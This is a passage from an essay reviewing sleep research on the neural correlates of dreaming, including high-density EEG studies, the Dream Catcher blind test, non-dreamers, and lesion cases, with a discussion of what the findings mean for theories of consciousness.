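Differences in recall can also produce a measured difference between dream reports and "nothing" reports when the sleepers don't differ in whether they were dreaming. Conduit, Crewther and Coleman (2001), in *Shedding old assumptions and consolidating what we know*, point out that people might dream throughout sleep but only sometimes recall it afterwards. Suppose they do, and researchers wake sleepers 100 times. Before 50 of these awakenings the brain is in a more aroused state and scores 20, and before the other 50 it scores 10. Arousal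 helps memory, so people recall 80% of the dreams from the aroused state and 20% of the others. The 50 dream reports then come from 40 awakenings that score 20 and ten that score 10, with an average of 18. The 50 "nothing" reports come from ten awakenings that score 20 and 40 that score 10, with an average of 12. The measured difference is again 6, although every sleeper was dreaming.

Arousal may help people recall dreams. *Increased Awakenings From Non-rapid Eye Movement Sleep Explain Differences in Dream Recall* (2019) describes the arousal-retrieval model, in which the sleeping brain does not store a dream for long, and the dream reaches long-term memory only if the sleeper then wakes for a while. People whose sleep is often interrupted tend to recall more dreams, though their sleep disorders could affect recall in other ways. In *Poor recall of eye-movement signals from Stage 2 compared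 to REM sleep* (2004), Conduit and colleagues also reported that people remembered eye-movement signals less well from N2 than from REM sleep. Differences in memory could therefore explain some of the gap in dream reports between those stages.

*The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet* (2020) concludes that comparing dream reports with "nothing" reports can reveal something about the activity that precedes recall, but not the neural correlates of dreaming. This is right about that comparison alone, but white dreams, in which people report having dreamed but recall no content, offer a partial check. Because neither white dream reports nor "nothing" reports describe any content, a difference in brain activity between them is unlikely to come from remembering details, although it could still come from remembering that there was a dream. A difference between white dreams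 and recalled dreams is harder to interpret. If white dreams are forgotten dreams, the difference reflects memory, but if they are faint dreams, it may reflect how strong the experience was.

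## Sleep with and without a dream report in the same person

When researchers compare one person's awakenings from a single stage of sleep, the person's general level of arousal is similar each time. Arousal differs when they compare REM sleep with N3, or waking people with people under anaesthesia or in a coma. Sleepers also aren't looking at pictures or pressing buttons, so none of the difference between sleep with and without a dream report comes from a task.

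Depth still varies within a stage, however, and much of the dispute about these experiments is over whether that variation explains their results.

### The experiments of 2017

Siclari and colleagues published the best-known comparison of this kind in 2017. They recorded sleepers with 256 electrodes, and woke and questioned them as in their 2013 study. They estimated which parts of the cortex had produced the EEG in the 20 seconds before the alarm. They then averaged each person's recordings for each kind of report and compared the averages within that person.

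The first experiment had 32 participants, aged 24 to 65, and 233 awakenings. The participants came from a larger group of 69, and each had given at least one dream report and one report of no experience from NREM sleep in the same night. For the second experiment, seven people practised with the questionnaire at home for two weeks and then spent five to ten nights in the laboratory, which yielded 815 awakenings.

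In N2, power between 1 and 4 Hz was lower before dream reports than before reports of no experience. The difference appeared on both sides at the back of the cortex, in the occipital lobe (which handles vision) and in two areas on the brain's inner surface, the precuneus and the posterior cingulate. Siclari and colleagues call this region the posterior hot zone. The trained group, whom the researchers woke from both N2 and N3, showed the same difference. The researchers found largely the same region in REM sleep, although only ten participants could contribute because people rarely report no experience from REM sleep.

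| Comparison | People | Slow activity (1–4 Hz) | Fast activity (20–50 Hz; 25–50 Hz in REM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream against no experience, NREM | 32 | Lower at the back | Higher at the back, in lateral frontal cortex and in the temporal lobes |
| White dream against no experience, NREM | 20 | Lower at the back | No clear difference |
| Dream against white dream, NREM | 20 | No clear difference | Higher in frontal and parietal areas |
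| Dream against no experience, REM | 10 | Lower at the back | Higher in frontal and temporal areas |

White dreams had the same reduction in slow activity as dreams that people could describe, so the reduction probably does not come from remembering what happened in the dream.

In NREM sleep, the difference in fast activity between dreams and no experience extended well beyond the hot zone, and in REM sleep it lay in frontal and temporal areas. Siclari and colleagues suggest that some of the frontal activity helps people recall a dream's content, since frontal areas also differed between dreams and white dreams. They leave open whether other frontal activity contributes to the experience itself, for instance to conscious thoughts. Their conclusion that the neural correlate of consciousness is "restricted to a posterior hot zone" therefore relies mainly on the slow activity. Slow activity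 in some areas outside the zone, such as the midcingulate region, also differed in the same direction in both experiments, but the differences did not reach statistical significance. When the researchers analysed the recordings, they also knew what the sleepers had reported.

### Matching brain activity to dream content

If the EEG before an awakening reflects the dream, it should also vary with what the person dreamt about. Siclari and colleagues tested this with REM dreams from the seven trained participants, measuring fast activity in the last eight seconds or less before the alarm. Fast activity was higher in frontal areas when the dream was more thought-like, and higher in parietal, occipital and temporal areas when it was more perceptual.

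The researchers also examined four regions that studies of waking people had linked to particular experiences. Fast activity was higher in the right fusiform face area when a dream contained faces, and in the right posterior parietal cortex when it had a definite setting. Fast activity was higher in the right superior temporal sulcus, which responds to the sight of moving bodies, when dreamers felt they were moving. It was also higher in Wernicke's area, which waking people use to understand language, when the dream contained speech.

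The statistical evidence for these four matches is fragile. If there were really no difference, the chance of a result at least as strong was between 2.3% and 4.8% for each region. But the researchers counted only differences in the direction they expected from an earlier analysis of the same data. Counting differences in either direction would double these figures, leaving only two of the four below the usual 5% limit. The matches are more credible because all four fit what researchers already knew about the waking brain. Horikawa and colleagues had also found something similar in 2013. They trained a computer program on the brain activity of waking people looking at pictures, and it could then identify some of the things people reported seeing as they fell asleep. Such matches are also hard to explain if people invent their dreams on waking.

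### Predicting the report in advance

In a third experiment, Siclari and colleagues tried to predict, before waking people, whether they would report a dream. Seven new participants wore 64 electrodes for three nights. They slept undisturbed on the first night, and the researchers ranked each minute of their NREM sleep by the amount of slow and fast activity over the hot zone. On the other two nights, a program monitored the EEG and triggered an awakening whenever it made a prediction. It predicted a dream when slow activity was in that person's lowest 15% and fast activity in the highest 15%, and no experience when the reverse was true.

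The researchers woke the participants 84 times and kept 62 predictions after discarding unsuitable recordings. Participants reported a dream in 33 of the 36 cases where the program predicted one, and no experience in 21 of the 26 cases where it predicted none. Overall, the program was right 87% of the time.

The task was easier than this figure suggests, because the program made predictions only at the extremes. On the first night, at most 15% of the minutes of NREM sleep could have met the conditions for predicting a dream, and at most 15% could have met the conditions for predicting no experience, so the program would have made no prediction for at least 70%. Slow activity over the hot zone was on average ten times as strong before predictions of no experience as before predictions of a dream. The participants were probably sleeping much more lightly when the program predicted dreams, and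 anything else that changes with the depth of sleep, including memory, could have helped make the predictions correct.

### Individual slow waves

Because power is an average over time, low power could mean few slow waves, small ones, or both. Siclari, Bernardi and colleagues (2018) therefore measured individual waves in 14 people for *Dreaming in NREM Sleep*. Before dream reports, slow waves were fewer, smaller and less steep than before reports of no experience, and sleep spindles were faster. The differences were clearest in central and posterior areas. This fits the idea that a part of the cortex cannot support experience while its neurons keep falling silent together.

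The one exception was a small number of very large, steep waves that occurred in frontal areas when slow activity was otherwise low. They came with bursts of fast activity, and after them people were more likely to recall what they had dreamt. Siclari and colleagues interpret these waves as brief local arousals that help people remember a dream. If so, some frontal activity before a dream report does reflect recall, as they had suggested in 2017. But arousal would then still vary within NREM sleep and affect the reports, a problem that comparisons within one stage are meant to avoid.

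### The Dream Catcher experiment

*The Dream Catcher experiment* (2020) was a hard test of the 2017 results, because one team collected the data and another interpreted them blind. The data team, in Turku, Finland, selected 54 one-minute recordings of NREM sleep from nine people. Each person supplied three recordings that preceded a dream report and three that preceded a report of dreamless sleep. The analysts, at Monash University in Australia, had to identify which recordings preceded dream reports. They made five attempts, and the data team told them more about how the recordings were grouped before each attempt after the first.

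| Attempt | What the analysts knew | Decisions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about who was sleeping or what they reported | 54 | 29 (54%) |
| 2 | Which recordings formed pairs, one with a dream and one without, from the same person | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| 3 | Also which six recordings came from each person | 27 | 16 (59%) |
| 4 | Also which three of the six had the same kind of report | 9 | 4 (44%) |
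| 5 | Also which 27 recordings in all had the same kind of report | 1 | 0 |

None of these scores is better than chance. On the first attempt, the analysts' program sorted the recordings into two groups by their similarity on 2,475 measures of EEG power, and the groups divided largely by person. In 24 of the 27 pairs, both recordings landed in the same group, although only one preceded a dream. EEGs evidently differ far more between people than between sleep with and without a dream in the same person.

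On later attempts the analysts used fewer measures, including several from an early version of the 2017 study, and added eye movements and muscle tone. They needed no sorting program for the last attempt, because they had two groups of 27 recordings and only had to say which group came before dreams. They compared slow and fast activity in the hot zone, and a measure of slow activity from a study by Scarpelli and colleagues. All three measures pointed to the same answer, which was wrong. Even a right answer would not have shown that the analysts could do better than chance, because they made only one decision.

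The experiment differed from the 2017 study in several ways that could have hidden a real effect. It had nine participants instead of 32. It used 25 EEG electrodes instead of 256, so the analysts could measure activity in the hot zone only roughly. All the recordings came from the first three or four hours of the night. Siclari and colleagues had counted any experience as a dream, but the data team kept only static dreams, in which the sleeper experiences a scene or some connected images but nothing develops. They did this because they wanted the reports to be more alike and because early NREM sleep yields few dreams with more action. If richer dreams change brain activity more, this choice excluded the dreams that would have been easiest to detect.

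A null result can rule out only effects large enough for the experiment to have detected. Researchers often express effect size as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual values. The Dream Catcher team calculated that, with nine people, they had an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 1.3, which is very large. On the same assumptions, their chance of detecting a *d* of 0.3 was only about 15%.

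The wrong answer on the last attempt is similarly informative. For any one measure, the averages of nine people would differ in the wrong direction about three times in 1,000 if the true *d* were 1.3, but about one time in four if it were 0.3. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large difference in EEG power before static dreams, at least one that 25 electrodes can detect, but a small or moderate difference is still entirely possible.

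### Dreaming or lighter sleep?

The Dream Catcher team also proposed that sleep depth could explain the earlier positive findings. Deeper NREM sleep has more slow waves, and older studies had found fewer dream reports from it. Researchers who don't match awakenings for depth could therefore find less slow activity before dreams simply because those awakenings came from lighter sleep. The team matched the amounts of N2 and N3 in each person's two sets of recordings, which may have removed the effect. Differences in depth could plausibly cause the same problem even within N2. Michalak and colleagues found that sleep felt lighter when the EEG had more fast activity relative to slow activity, the same pattern that other researchers have found before dreams.

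Sleep depth is unlikely to explain the whole difference. In the 2017 study, the difference was concentrated at the back of the brain and also appeared in REM sleep, where depth in this sense does not apply. The explanation also requires people to dream less, or at least report fewer dreams, in deeper NREM sleep, and the evidence for that is mixed. Wong and colleagues' analysis of their pooled database found that the odds of a dream report fell from N1 to N2 and again from N2 to N3. But Stucky found no reliable difference between N2 and N3, either in the same database or across the published studies. The larger set of Finnish awakenings from which the Dream Catcher recordings came also showed no reliable difference between these stages.

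Stucky's result is also a problem for Siclari and colleagues. If slow waves suppress experience, people should report clearly fewer dreams from N3 than from N2, because N3 has many more slow waves. A defender of the hot zone could reply that only slow waves at the back of the brain matter. But that reply works only if those slow waves are not much more common in N3 than in N2, or if something else in N3 offsets their effect.

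### Ruby's objections and the earlier studies

Perrine Ruby criticises the 2017 study in *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*. Besides the problem of forgotten dreams, she argues that people cannot say exactly when a dream happened or how long it lasted, so the 20 seconds of EEG that researchers analyse may not include it. Siclari and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for the last experience before the alarm, but they had to trust the sleepers' judgement about what came last.

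Ruby also argues that activity in the hot zone could reflect recall, because the zone includes the temporo-parietal junction, which has a role in memory for past events. The results for white dreams only partly address this argument, because people who report white dreams still remember having dreamt.

The most serious objection concerns fourteen earlier studies that compared the EEG before awakenings with and without dream recall. Siclari and colleagues cited none of them, and according to Ruby, the studies' results were inconsistent. Stucky notes that only about half of the studies in Ruby's review found a link between dream reports and delta activity.

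The Dream Catcher team described some of the disagreement by comparing the two studies by Siclari and colleagues with three other studies of NREM sleep by Esposito and colleagues (2004), Chellappa and colleagues (2011), and Scarpelli and colleagues (2017).

| Study | People | Awakenings | Electrodes | Slow activity before a dream report | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esposito and colleagues | 11 | 22, at night | 19 | Lower in frontal and temporal areas | Less alpha activity in several areas |
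| Chellappa and colleagues | 17 | 170, from naps | 12 | Lower in frontal and central areas | Less activity at spindle frequencies |
| Scarpelli and colleagues | 14 | 28, in the afternoon | 28 | Lower in left frontal and temporal areas | None listed |
| Siclari and colleagues, 2017 | 32 | 233, at night | 256 | Lower in parietal and occipital areas | More fast activity in several areas |
| Siclari and colleagues, 2018 | 12 of 14 analysed | 735, at night | 252 | Fewer and smaller slow waves, mainly in posterior and central areas | More fast spindles |

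All five studies found less slow activity before dream reports, but in different places. The three with at most 28 electrodes found the difference towards the front and sides of the head, and the two with about 250 found it mainly towards the back. Recordings with more electrodes locate activity better, so it is reasonable to give those two studies more weight. But both come from the same research group, and the five studies also differ in the time of day and in what they counted as a dream. *EEG microstates of dreams* (Bréchet, Brunet and colleagues, 2020) mentions further findings that fit neither pattern, including lower alpha activity over the temporal lobes and weaker very slow oscillations across the whole head.

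Ruby concludes that the method is unreliable. But a real, modest difference could also produce a link in half the studies, because studies with small samples often miss such differences. These mixed results are much harder to reconcile with an effect strong enough to reveal from an ordinary stretch of EEG whether a particular sleeper is dreaming.

### Larger datasets

Single laboratories rarely collect enough data to settle such questions, which is partly why Wong and colleagues built the pooled DREAM database. To test how well EEG predicts a report, they used the 30 seconds before each report in six of the database's 20 datasets, all with comparable recordings. They could use only the three electrodes that all six datasets shared, over the front, centre and back of the right side of the head.

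They gave a computer program three sets of measures. The first contained the power in six frequency bands at each electrode (18 measures). The second contained 66 statistics describing the shape and regularity of the unfiltered signal. The third contained the same statistics calculated separately for each frequency band (396 measures).

They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen recording from before a dream report than to a randomly chosen one from before a report of no experience. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect discrimination yields 1.

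| Sleep | Dream reports | Reports of no experience | Most successful measures | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NREM | 456 | 252 | Power in six bands | 0.586 |
| REM | 282 | 51 | Signal statistics for each band | 0.700 |

Both AUCs were reliably better than those of programs trained on shuffled labels, but the NREM AUC was only a little better than guessing. If the program's scores follow bell curves with equal spread, an AUC of 0.586 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.3, and an AUC of 0.700 to about 0.7. The Dream Catcher team would probably have missed a difference of either size.

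Even these modest scores may overstate how much can be learned about dreaming from the EEG. The NREM analysis combined N1, N2 and N3, and people report dreams far more often from N1, so a program that only recognised N1 would beat chance. Wong and colleagues also split the recordings at random into sets for training and testing. A random split can put recordings from one person, or one laboratory, in both sets, and the program may then rely on differences between people that have nothing to do with their dreams. The scores may also understate what the EEG could show, because three electrodes are far too few to measure the hot zone properly. In a separate analysis of the same six datasets, which is relevant to the dispute about depth, an automatic sleep scorer was more likely to classify NREM sleep as waking when a dream report followed.

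The largest high-density study so far avoids some of these problems. For *Neural Signatures of Conscious Experience During Sleep*, a 2026 conference abstract, Selte, Haworth and colleagues recorded 115 healthy people with 185 electrodes and woke them 698 times. Participants reported dreams after 341 awakenings and none after the other 357. The researchers reduced the EEG from the minute before each awakening to 20 measures of power and of coordination between areas. They trained three kinds of program and tested each only on people whose recordings were not used to train it.

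All three programs had an AUC of 0.82, which corresponds to a *d* of about 1.3. Slow activity at the back of the head was lower before dream reports and was the most useful measure. Measures from the back predicted better than those from the front, and the two together predicted best. Slow activity at the front was higher before dream reports, the opposite of what Esposito, Chellappa and Scarpelli had found. This might be connected with the large frontal waves that Siclari and colleagues described in 2018, but the abstract reports no test of this.

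The figure of 0.82 is probably somewhat too high as an estimate of how well EEG reveals dreaming within one sleep stage. Selte and colleagues describe choosing the 20 measures before testing the programs, and if they used all the participants to choose them, the test was not fully independent. They also give one score for sleep as a whole, so a program can gain accuracy by recognising REM sleep, from which people usually report dreams.

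### Which findings replicate

High-density EEG studies have now found reduced slow activity at the back of the brain before dream reports in several groups of sleepers. Cataldi, Stephan and colleagues (2024) also found it in people with NREM parasomnias, disorders such as sleepwalking in which people move or act while partly asleep. In *Shared EEG correlates between non-REM parasomnia experiences and dreams*, they analysed the 20 seconds before such episodes began. Slow activity in posterior areas was lower and fast activity higher when patients later reported an experience than when they reported none. The region resembled the one found in 2017.

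These replications are not very independent. Tononi's group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison carried out the 2017 and 2026 studies, and Siclari worked on the 2017, 2018 and 2024 ones. The next step would be for another laboratory to use dense recordings, match the awakenings for slow activity elsewhere in the brain, and keep the analysts blind to the reports. If the posterior difference still appeared, lighter sleep would no longer be a plausible explanation for it.

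The evidence for other proposed signs of dreaming is weaker. Fast activity has appeared in different places in different comparisons, and the 2026 abstract does not list it among its main differences. Several teams have also tested EEG complexity, which is roughly how varied and unpredictable the signal is. *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity* (2026) reviews two studies of sleep and one of sedation with the anaesthetic propofol. Overall complexity did not differ between periods with and without a reported dream in any of them.

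Recordings alone cannot show whether posterior slow waves prevent experience or only accompany its absence. To investigate this, Juan and colleagues played sounds timed to strengthen sleepers' slow waves. According to Stucky, participants then had more white dreams and more often reported nothing. More reports of nothing would be expected if slow waves suppress experience, but the sounds may instead have interfered with storing or retrieving dreams, which would more easily explain the white dreams. Researchers at the University of Zurich are now working with Siclari on a more targeted version that strengthens slow waves at the back of the brain and measures how often and how vividly people dream.

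## People who report no dreams and people who have lost them

Experiments that compare a sleeper's dream reports with the same sleeper's reports of having experienced nothing exclude people who never report dreams. These people could be valuable for testing theories of consciousness. If someone had normal REM sleep but never experienced anything during it, researchers could look for what that person's sleeping brain lacks.

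Discussions of "non-dreamers" often group together healthy people who seldom recall a dream, people who say they have never had one, and patients who say that brain damage ended their dreams. People in any of these groups might dream without remembering it, but the evidence for this is much better for some groups than for others.

### Why some people seldom recall dreams

People who seldom recall dreams at home do have them. In the 1959 study that Stucky cites, they reported dreams after 17% of awakenings from NREM sleep. People also underestimate how often they dream. Elce and colleagues' Italian volunteers estimated that they had averaged 2.7 dreams a week over the previous three months, but then recorded about five a week, including white dreams. Part of the gap must come from the method, because the volunteers counted any experience as a dream and only had to speak into a recorder.

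Interest in dreams was one of the best predictors of a morning dream report. Participants rated their agreement with six statements, such as "dreams are random nonsense from the brain", which gave an interest score between −12 and 12. Each extra point raised the odds of a report by about 9%. If one person had a 60% chance of reporting a dream, someone who scored ten points higher would have about a 78% chance, if nothing else differed. People whose minds often wander when awake also reported more dreams.

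People who are interested in dreams may have more of them or just remember more of them. Elce and colleagues suspect that memory is not the whole explanation, because interest in dreams predicted whether people reported a dream but not whether they could recall its content. This contrast is weaker than it looks, because the estimated effect on content pointed the same way, was more than half as large, and lost statistical significance only after the researchers corrected for testing many predictors.

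The link with mind wandering is also ambiguous. The same brain network may produce both daydreams and dreams, so that people who have many of one have many of the other. Or people who daydream may pay more attention to their inner lives and so remember their dreams better. *Individual traits and experiences predict the content of dreams* found that people with more interest in dreams described more immersive dreams but not more immersive waking experiences. A general habit of attending to one's inner life does not easily explain this difference, although interested people might still try harder to hold on to a dream when they wake. All the predictors together accounted for only about 17% of the variation in whether people reported a dream.

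### The brains of frequent and rare recallers

Perrine Ruby, who criticized the 2017 EEG study, belongs to a group in Lyon that looks for lasting brain differences that explain how often people recall dreams. The group's paper *Dream Recall Frequency Is Associated With Medial Prefrontal Cortex White-Matter Density* defines frequent recallers as people who recall a dream on more than three days a week, and rare recallers as people who recall one on fewer than two days a month.

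According to earlier work, people can stop reporting dreams after damage to the temporo-parietal junction, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, or to the white matter (connecting fibres) of the medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. *Resting Brain Activity Varies with Dream Recall Frequency Between Subjects* (Eichenlaub, Nicolas and colleagues, 2014) followed this up using positron emission tomography, which tracks blood flow with a radioactive tracer. It tested whether healthy people who often recall dreams also differ in these areas from those who rarely do. As Scarpelli and colleagues summarise the results, frequent recallers had more blood flow in the temporo-parietal junction during N3, REM sleep and waking, and in the medial prefrontal cortex during REM sleep and waking.

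Both differences were also present when everyone was awake and conscious, so neither alone can be what separates sleep with experience from sleep without it. Such a lasting difference could affect how much people dream, how well they remember their dreams, or both. The team says in Neuroscience News' *Why Does the Brain Remember Dreams?* that the groups differ in memory for dreams but that its results "do not exclude that they also differ in dream production".

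Later work mostly supports the memory explanation. Vallat, Lajnef and colleagues (2017), in *Increased Evoked Potentials to Arousing Auditory Stimuli during Sleep*, played sounds through the night to 18 frequent and 18 rare recallers. Frequent recallers have stronger brain responses to sounds and spend more time awake during the night. Waking up could help them store their dreams, as the arousal-retrieval model proposes. *Increased Awakenings From Non-rapid Eye Movement Sleep Explain Differences in Dream Recall* attributes differences in recall between healthy people specifically to awakenings from NREM sleep. Scarpelli and colleagues also cite a finding that, in the minutes just after waking, frequent recallers have stronger connections between areas involved in memory and the default mode network, a set of areas that is active when the mind turns inward.

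General alertness is probably not the full explanation. In *Brain reactivity to emotion persists in NREM sleep*, people who recalled more dreams had larger brain responses to emotional voices, but not to neutral ones, during NREM sleep. But these studies give no evidence that rare recallers sleep without experience.

### People who say they have never dreamed

People who say they have never dreamed are much less common than a questionnaire suggests. *Non-dreamers* (2003) describes a survey of 534 patients at a sleep laboratory, 6.5% of whom ticked an answer saying they had never dreamed. When the researchers telephoned such people and questioned them further, the proportion fell to 0.38%.

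The researchers then woke 16 people who still said they had never dreamed, 36 times in all, including from REM sleep. None reported a dream. They also woke 12 people who dreamed extremely rarely and had last dreamed an average of 13.5 years earlier. In 32 awakenings, three of them reported one dream each. The two groups did not differ in their sleep recordings, illnesses or backgrounds.

The non-dreamers' accounts are therefore believable. If they could report a dream after even one awakening in ten, there would be only about a 2% chance of no reports in 36 awakenings. Ordinary sleepers report dreams from most REM awakenings, so these people are not ordinary dreamers who forget their dreams by morning. *Non-dreamers* concludes that they "might not experience dreaming". But three of the rare dreamers reported dreams after years without recalling any, so people who never recall dreams may still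 have them. With so few reports, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance. And since the researchers asked about dreams, some of the 16 may have had thoughts or faint sensations that they did not mention.

Patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder often act out the dreams they later describe, so their behaviour can provide evidence of dreaming even when they remember nothing. In *Evidence that non-dreamers do dream*, Herlin, Arnulf and colleagues interviewed 289 of these patients. Eight had recalled no dream for at least ten years, and four of these had never recalled one. The other four had last recalled a dream between 10 and 56 years earlier.

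All eight talked or acted out complex scenes in their sleep every night or nearly every night, and did the same in REM sleep while the team filmed them. Discover's *Does Everyone Dream?* quotes the description of a 73-year-old man who stopped recalling dreams at 20 and began to yell and thrash in his sleep at 53. On video he argued with an invisible person, swore, kicked, boxed and threw things. He asked what he could make to eat and then, in a high-pitched voice, told someone to stay where they were. When a nurse questioned him immediately afterwards, he recalled no dream. Another of the eight, who had given up smoking, seemed to enjoy a cigarette while asleep, according to Quartz's *If you think you aren’t dreaming at night, you’re probably wrong*. None of the eight could recall a dream when the team woke them suddenly from REM sleep.

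Herlin and colleagues compared the eight with 17 patients of similar age who had the same disorder and did recall dreams. Quartz reports that one of the 17 fought with his pillow and said on waking that he had been fighting pterodactyls. The two groups did not differ in their sleep, treatment or cognitive abilities. The Paris Brain Institute's *Science of dreams* (2015) adds that the eight had normal memories and could picture the Eiffel Tower with their eyes closed. According to the institute, the most likely explanation is that their brains do not store their dreams.

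This is good evidence that some people who say they never dream do dream. Other patients who behave the same way report dreams, and it would be odd if only some of the people who argue with an imaginary opponent in their sleep were experiencing anything. The evidence is not conclusive because, as Discover suggests, these patients could be acting as if they were dreaming without having any experience. The lack of differences between the groups is also weak evidence, since one group has only eight members.

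The method can identify people who dream and forget, but not people who don't dream, so it can't show that everyone dreams. As both Discover and Quartz point out, someone who had no dreams would have none to act out. That person could have the disorder without anyone noticing, and would never come to a sleep clinic because of it.

The institute suggests showing non-recallers a video of their own night, or giving them a word or situation from it, to see whether that brings back the dream. If a patient then described details that the cue did not contain and that fitted other parts of the recording, forgetting would be by far the best explanation for the missing dream reports. Patients might invent a dream to fit the cue, so the researchers would need to try cues from other people's nights too. If a patient still remembered nothing, it would remain unclear whether they had dreamed.

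### Patients who stopped dreaming after brain damage

Higher blood flow in frequent recallers could cause their recall, result from it or be a by-product of something else. Brain damage can provide stronger evidence. If people lose an ability when a brain area is destroyed, that area, or the fibres running through it, contributed something the rest of the brain could not immediately replace.

The largest body of evidence comes from the neuropsychologist Mark Solms, who interviewed 332 patients with various kinds of brain damage in Johannesburg and London between 1985 and 1995 (*Perchance to Dream*, The Scientist). He published the results in 1997. Of the 321 patients who gave a definite answer about whether they still dreamed, 112 (34.9%) said they had stopped completely since their illness began, compared with one of 29 control subjects.

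Solms linked the loss of dreaming to damage in two regions. One is the junction of the parietal, temporal and occipital lobes, which supports mental imagery and the sense of space. The other is the white matter deep in the front of both frontal lobes. Records of past brain operations also support the link to the frontal region, because many of the patients stopped reporting dreams. But the operations also dulled patients' initiative and imagination. Healthy people with little interest in dreams report fewer of them, so some of these patients may have still dreamed but stopped noticing or mentioning it.

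Solms (2000), in *Dreaming and REM sleep are controlled by different brain mechanisms*, argued that the damage stops dreams from occurring. It has no appreciable effect on how often REM sleep occurs, how long it lasts or how many eye movements it contains. Drugs that increase or decrease dopamine's action can also change dreaming without changing REM sleep. Solms therefore proposed that a forebrain pathway, probably one that uses dopamine, produces dreams, and that REM sleep is only one of several things that can activate it.

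The evidence distinguishes dreaming from REM sleep well, but not from dream recall. The dopamine pathway might help people store dreams or take enough interest in them to recall them. In *The Neural Correlates of Dreaming Have Not Been Identified Yet*, Ruby makes a similar point about the temporo-parietal junction, toward the back of the brain. This region is more active in people who recall many dreams, and Ruby takes the lesion studies as further evidence that it helps with recall.

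Testing a patient's daytime memory does not settle this disagreement. *Relationship Between Epilepsy and Dreaming* notes that people with severe amnesia can report dreams even after damage to both hippocampi, the structures most closely associated with forming new memories. Poor waking memory therefore does not always prevent dream reports. Good waking memory in a patient who reports no dreams may not mean that the patient has stopped dreaming. Herlin's eight patients remembered daytime events normally, but if they were dreaming, they forgot every dream.

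In 2004, Matthias Bischof and Claudio Bassetti described a patient who reported a total loss of dreams after strokes in the territory of both posterior cerebral arteries, which supply the back of the brain. The patient still had REM sleep, so a loss of REM sleep cannot explain the report. The case does not show whether the patient still had experiences during REM sleep.

The location of the damage is also uncertain evidence. It was mainly on the inner surface of the occipital and temporal lobes, not in the parietal region that Solms had identified. But the strokes also seem to have reached the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus connected to the parietal lobe, so the parietal lobe may have worked badly without being damaged itself. The area a stroke damages depends on the blood supply and can include regions with different functions, so researchers need several patients with different but overlapping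 damage to find the area responsible.

Dreams that survive brain damage are easier to interpret than dreams that disappear, because the patient must have produced and recalled them without the damaged tissue. According to *Dreaming* (2005), damage to dorsolateral prefrontal cortex leaves dreaming largely unaffected, while damage to visual areas where the occipital and temporal lobes meet can impair only the visual quality of dreams. This visual impairment is hard to explain as a general failure of recall, because these patients remember the rest of the dream. Such cases are rare, however, with only about 1% of Solms's patients reporting dreams without vision.

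### What each theory would gain from a true non-dreamer

Suppose researchers established that someone with ordinary REM sleep never had any experience during it. Every theory that makes a prediction about this case implies that something would be missing from the person's REM sleep, and researchers could use recordings to check whether it was.

Recurrent processing theory would be most at risk, because it requires the least for experience. If feedback in the person's visual cortex were as strong and lasting as in people who dream, local feedback would not be enough for experience. If the feedback were weak, the theory would gain a good deal of support, particularly if the rest of the cortex were working normally. Higher-order theorists would welcome strong feedback without experience, but would still have to show that the higher-order representation was missing rather than infer it from the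 lack of experience.

Workspace theory predicts that the person's brain never ignites in REM sleep. Ignition would therefore be a serious problem for the theory. A lack of ignition would fit it well but would also fit several rivals, because a brain with too little sensory activity has nothing to broadcast. Integrated information theory predicts that the sleeping cortex breaks up into small, separate structures. Measuring the complexity of the EEG response to a magnetic pulse would test this roughly, and a response as complex as a waking person's would count against the theory. Such a person would not be evidence for or against predictive processing, but might help its proponents learn what condition for experience to add.

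A patient who acted out a fight while asleep without experiencing it would be even more informative. Arguing, aiming a blow and throwing an object all have to fit the same imagined scene, so many of the brain's systems would have to share information about it. Workspace theorists would need to explain why this sharing did not make the patient conscious of the fight. But if the patient experienced the fight and then forgot it, the case would be consistent with every theory.

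But researchers would have to show that a sleeper has no experiences without relying on any of the theories under test, and nobody has done this for a single person. A partial check would be to apply the EEG programs that Selte and colleagues trained in 2026 to people who never report dreams. If the programs predicted dreams as often in them as in people who do report dreams, it would become more likely that they dream and forget. But the programs were trained on remembered dreams and may partly detect brain activity that helps people remember, so predicting few dreams would not show that these people had none.

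### Why comparing different people is a weaker test

Brains differ in countless ways that have nothing to do with dreaming, and these differences can hide the one that researchers want to find. Suppose that a measure of brain activity is 4 points higher during a dream. Suppose also that people's usual scores vary with a standard deviation of 10, and that each person's score varies from one awakening to the next with a standard deviation of 3. These numbers are invented. If researchers take one score from each of 18 dreamers and 18 non-dreamers, the standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically shifts it, is

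√[2 × (10² + 3²) ÷ 18] ≈ 3.5

The true difference of 4 is barely larger than this, so the study would probably miss it. Now suppose that the researchers take two scores from each of 18 people, one with a dream and one without. Each person's usual level cancels out, and the standard error is

√[2 × 3² ÷ 18] = 1

The difference is now four times the standard error, with half as many people. It is realistic to assume that EEG differs more between people than between states, because the Dream Catcher analysts found that their program sorted recordings largely by sleeper.

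More participants would rule out chance, but a difference in frequent recallers' sleep would still be hard to interpret. Frequent recallers also wake more, react more to sounds and have different daytime blood flow, any of which could explain the difference. *EEG oscillations during sleep and dream recall* points out that comparisons between people cannot distinguish a lasting trait of the dreamer from the state of the brain during a particular dream. Comparisons within the same person hold those traits constant.

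Elce and colleagues found a link between long, light sleep and dream reports across one person's nights as well as between different people, so differences between people don't fully explain it. Scarpelli and colleagues cite a more striking change within people. Volunteers who slept after a long period without sleep recalled almost no dreams the next morning, so a person who normally reports dreams can become a non-recaller for a night.

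Studies of brain damage compare each patient's dreaming before and after the damage, but researchers usually have only the patient's memory of how often they dreamed before. A stronger study would recruit people about to have brain surgery, wake them from the same stages of sleep before and after the operation, and ask about any experience, not just dreams.

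## What the sleep evidence means for workspace, recurrent and integrated information theories

The back of the cortex tends to have less slow activity before people report a dream than before they report no experience. Lighter sleep or better recall may explain part of this difference. But if most of the difference reflects experience, it seems to favour theories that can place experience at the back of the cortex, such as recurrent processing theory and integrated information theory. It seems to count against workspace theory, which in Dehaene's version also requires prefrontal neurons.

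### Dreaming with slow waves at the front of the brain

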